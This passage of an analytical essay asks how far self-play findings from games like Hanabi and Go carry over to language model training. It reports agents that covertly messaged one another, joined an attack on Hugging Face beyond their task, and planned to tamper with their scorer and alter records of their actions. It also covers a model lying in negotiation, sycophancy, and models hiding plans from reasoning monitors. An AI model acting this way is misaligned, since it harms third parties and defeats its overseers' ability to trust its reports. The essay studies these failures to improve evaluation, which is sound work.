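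Both can be true, because the equally good alternative to being truthful in English is being truthful in another language. Lying in English is not an equally good alternative, since listeners would soon have no reason to believe anything. A model could give "illusions" a private meaning and still be truthful in its altered language. It could also use English words with their usual meanings and state falsehoods, as Piche and colleagues' Qwen model did when it misstated which hand beat which. The colour hints in Hanabi provide evidence about changes of language but very little about lying.

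Bicchieri also distinguishes social norms from moral rules. Someone who follows honesty as a social norm might give it up on finding that everyone else lies, whereas a moral rule need not depend on what others do. Developers presumably want a model to treat honesty as a moral rule, since some of the people and programs it deals with will lie.

### Departures that pay

Separately trained Hanabi agents end up with different codes because the score is the same whichever code they use, but much misconduct by language models happens because it earns more reward. Sullivan and Koller make this distinction in their own study. They exclude cases in which a model repeats one word because a flawed reward model scores it highly, and look only at new usage that is internally coherent.

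An incident in July 2026 shows the difference between conventions and human norms. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and some of the tasks were impossible to solve as intended. The agents, which were copies of the models, were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

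METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the agents' chains of thought, in which they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. According to Greenblatt (2026), a co-investigator who published a summary under the same title, the reason they gave most often for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

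Incentive explains the attack better than convention does, because the attack would have given the agents the same advantage if they had all written textbook English. Their reasoning was also mostly clear enough for the investigators to classify their motives, though a few passages remained obscure.

The agents developed conventions, such as using the terms HOLD and STOP to manage shared resources. They also sent messages so compressed that METR thought them hard to understand without more context, though other agents often seemed to understand them immediately. METR suggests that copies of the same or similar models, working on similar tasks, already share context that a stranger lacks. This resembles what happens among copies in self-play, but the shorthand only helped the agents coordinate and gave them no reason to attack.

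Even so, a simple explanation based on reward is incomplete. The agents had found a way to produce correct-looking answers within hours. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted these answers, but the agents wrongly expected it to check how they had got them. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, and METR reports a general inclination to help peers. METR did not investigate how training had produced this behaviour, so the incident cannot show that reward for passing tests taught the agents to act this way.

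A defender of the analogy can reply that indifference and incentive are two versions of the same fault, since in both the reward omits something people care about. The penalised formula also covers both cases, because the value difference is zero for an arbitrary departure and positive for one that increases the reward.

That reply is correct about the cause, but arbitrary departures and those that increase reward call for different remedies. When nothing else is adapting, any positive penalty is enough to favour the human habit over an equally rewarded alternative, but if the alternative earns more, the penalty must outweigh the gain. Arbitrary departures should also vary across training runs, while those that increase reward should mostly go the same way.

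In an experiment by Han and colleagues, several models shifted toward the higher-scoring choice. The researchers gave four models mathematics problems to solve either directly, with a deduction of 0.2 points, or with a coding tool, with a deduction of 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one, so a correct answer to an easy problem netted 1 point if the model solved it directly and 0.5 if it used the tool. On a hard problem, using the tool gave a higher expected score if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points.

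After working through easy problems, all four models used the tool less on hard ones. In one version that Han and colleagues had fine-tuned to use it, tool use fell from 57% to 17% and accuracy from 59% to 45%. Under the experiment's scoring, that model gained about 0.2 points per hard problem by using the tool less but lost 0.7 through lower accuracy. It had carried over a habit that helped its score on easy problems to hard ones, where the habit hurt it. The models' weights didn't change during the experiment, so the shift came entirely from the record of earlier rounds in the prompt.

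Some behaviour has both causes. If a developer penalises long chains of thought, a model gets more reward for being brief, but its choice between "Dg" and "D" as an abbreviation of "Dog" may still be arbitrary.

### Whether anyone can see the failure

The Hanabi agent's failure with people showed in the score, regardless of what the club members thought of their partner. A language model often has no such independent score. If its judges like what it writes, its reward stays high even when the text misleads them or its private reasoning has become hard to follow.

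Self-play agents, like language models, can look successful during training. Their problems show up when researchers pair them with partners they didn't train with. Researchers can test language models in a similar way, as Lazaridou and colleagues did when they replaced the trained listener with people and used a score that didn't depend on a judge's approval.

Such a test detects a private code because a reader who misunderstands will choose badly. It is less suited to detecting deceit, which works best when the reader understands the message. When GPT-5 nano accepted the Qwen model's false account of the rules, a tester who counted only completed deals would have recorded a success. To detect the lie, the tester has to check what each side knew and what the deal was worth to the reader.

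The July incident is another reason not to rely on scores. At least 20% of the agents in METR's sample showed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions to satisfy the automatic scorer, though Greenblatt adds that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Whatever their motive, agents that succeeded would have received a passing grade, and investigators learned of the plans by reading the agents' reasoning. The comparison with Hanabi therefore holds for private codes that an outside reader can test, but it is falsely reassuring about conduct aimed at the scorer.

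### Where human judgement enters

RLHF differs from pure self-play because people's preferences shape its reward. DORA could settle on habits that no Diplomacy player would choose, and nobody's opinion of those habits affected its training. An assistant that wrote to its users in a private code would score badly with any rater who saw the code and could not read it.

Human raters make RLHF different from self-play, but they protect human norms only in what they see and notice. When RLVR scores only the final answer, it treats the reasoning more as self-play would than as RLHF would.

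Developers sometimes choose not to apply human judgement to a model's reasoning during training. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. The general worry is that a model penalized for writing down a bad plan may learn to carry it out without writing it down. Scoring the reasoning could therefore restore ordinary wording but also reward concealment. DeepSeek's language-consistency reward avoids part of this problem because it scores only the language the reasoning is written in, not the plan. A judge who rewards clarity more broadly would have to assess the wording separately from the plan, which is hard when the clearest wording is also what most exposes a bad plan.

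### Departures worth having

Some departures from human behaviour are improvements. In a 2016 game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that its developers estimated a human would choose about one time in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game. Professionals later adopted other moves that Go programs favoured, including an early invasion of the corner that teachers had long discouraged.

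An anchor to human play could have prevented such a move. For example, people might choose the ordinary move half the time and the rare one once in 10,000, while the rare move raises the chance of winning by two percentage points. With a penalty coefficient of 0.01, the best policy plays the rare move about once for every 700 times it plays the ordinary one. The rare move becomes the more likely of the two only when the coefficient falls below about 0.0023. Diplodocus mostly used 0.0001 for its own moves, which is too low to prevent this one.

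The Go move was useful partly because no partner had to interpret it. Players could also study it afterwards, try it themselves and see whether they won more often. But players gain nothing by adopting a hint that secretly means "play your second card", because it works no better than the hint they already use. Sometimes a new convention is better, as hunting together was in Lerer and Peysakhovich's stag hunt, but then everyone has to change at once to benefit.

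A language model's departures from human norms are usually worthwhile when it reaches new conclusions, but not when it adopts new wording. People can learn from a surprising proof written in ordinary mathematical English. Restricting the model to arguments people already make could prevent it from producing that proof, while restricting it to ordinary words need not limit it nearly as much. However, a KL penalty can't impose one restriction without the other.

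There are exceptions even for wording. Sullivan and Koller cite work from 2026 that trained models to form new expressions with a partner during a conversation to communicate more efficiently. People do this when they shorten a long description after using it a few times. The new expressions differ from most recorded text, but the person in the conversation helps to create them.

In Go, a win also settles whether an odd move was good. Many subjects lack such a test, and political or medical advice can seldom be judged so quickly. Where people can't check a model's departure from human norms by their own standards, they may be unable to tell an insight from an error that happens to score well, so the case for anchoring the model to those norms is stronger, despite the drawbacks.

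### What the human record contains

People deceive one another and make mistakes, so a model that stays near human data will do some of both. Bicchieri describes a culture in which many people condemn corruption and the law forbids bribery, yet bribery is widespread and tolerated. A policy cloned from officials' behaviour in that culture would take bribes, and the record of that behaviour might contain little trace of the norm against bribery.

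Prohibitions are especially hard to learn from behaviour. When people obey one, the forbidden act seldom appears, and Bicchieri points out that an observer cannot tell from its absence alone whether a norm forbids it or people don't want to do it. Text about human behaviour helps, because people also write about what they disapprove of. But a language model's training data contains both lies and complaints about lying, and a penalty for moving away from that data does not by itself favour the complaints.

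Some norms are also bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions norms that discriminate against women and minorities, and work on how duels and honour killings can become stable. A reference model that captured such norms perfectly would be a poor guide to good conduct.

Still, the penalty does little to stop a model from improving on people. If the reference deceives in 5% of negotiations, a model that never deceives is only about 0.05 nats away, while one that deceives in half of them is 0.83 nats away. But the penalty alone doesn't push the rate below 5%. The reward has to favour honesty for that to happen, and if deceit earns more reward, training pushes the rate up instead.

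### Five questions about a training run

Whether self-play is a good analogy for language models depends on the behaviour as well as the training method, so the questions below should be asked about each behaviour separately.

1. **Is the reward indifferent?** Compare the human way of doing something with an alternative that completes the task equally well. If both earn the same, the choice between them may be a matter of convention.
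2. **Does departure pay?** If the alternative earns more, expect the model to move toward it for that reason. Include gains that come from errors in the reward, and gains from saving time or tokens.
3. **Must a human respond during training?** A person who has to understand the text and act on it can correct a private code. A fixed reward model offers only a record of earlier judgements, and a program that checks answers offers none.
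4. **Does the reference embody the norm?** A penalty toward a model that writes clear English can protect clear English. It protects honesty only as far as the reference is honest, and if there is no penalty, the model has only its starting weights.
5. **Do separate runs diverge?** Divergence suggests that the choice was arbitrary. If all the runs change in the same way, look for an incentive or for something they inherited from a shared starting model.

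The game results apply best to language models when following human norms doesn't affect the reward, no human responds to the model during training, the human reference is weak or absent, and separate training runs develop different conventions. When leaving human norms raises the reward, research on reward hacking is a better guide. The table applies the questions to three cases.

| | RLVR on new mathematics, no penalty | Assistant trained by RLHF | Two copies trained to negotiate |
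|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in question | Wording of the reasoning | Flattering the user | Private code; greedy demands |
| Is the reward indifferent? | Yes, if only the answer counts | No | To the code, if only the copies must understand it; not to greed |
| Does departure pay? | Not for wording alone | Yes, if raters like flattery | A code might, if it's more efficient; greed often does |
| Must a human respond? | No | Only through recorded judgements | No |
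| Does the reference embody the norm? | No penalty, only the starting model | Partly | Usually for English; less surely for fairness |
| Do separate runs diverge? | Some weak evidence that they do | Probably not | Untested for codes; greed recurred across model families |

The analogy is a reasonable guide to how a model's wording might change during RLVR on new mathematics, though the evidence that separate runs drift in different directions is only suggestive. If the developer also rewards brevity, some shorthand will earn reward, and self-play becomes a less direct comparison. Even without that added reward, the model has an incentive to produce false proofs that fool the checker.

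The analogy mostly fails for an assistant trained by RLHF. Han and colleagues mention sycophancy, in which a model gives agreeable but untrue answers to please its evaluators. The model does this because approval earns reward, so a model from another run with the same raters should learn much the same behavior. Pairing assistants from separate runs would reveal little, since each might easily understand the other's flattery. A developer would learn more by having informed judges check the facts and by testing whether the answers change when a user states an opinion. The self-play analogy applies only to small habits of wording that the raters never notice.

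For **two copies that learn to negotiate**, the answer depends on whether the developer is looking for a private code or for greed. A private code can persist if both copies keep learning and only they need to understand the messages. This is the closest of the three cases to Hanabi, and pairing copies from separate runs (cross-play) would test for such a code directly. A code is less likely if an outside reader must recognise the agreement, as in Anantaprayoon and colleagues' experiment. Cross-play would not detect greed, so the developer would also have to see how each agent treats a partner who is honest and willing to share.
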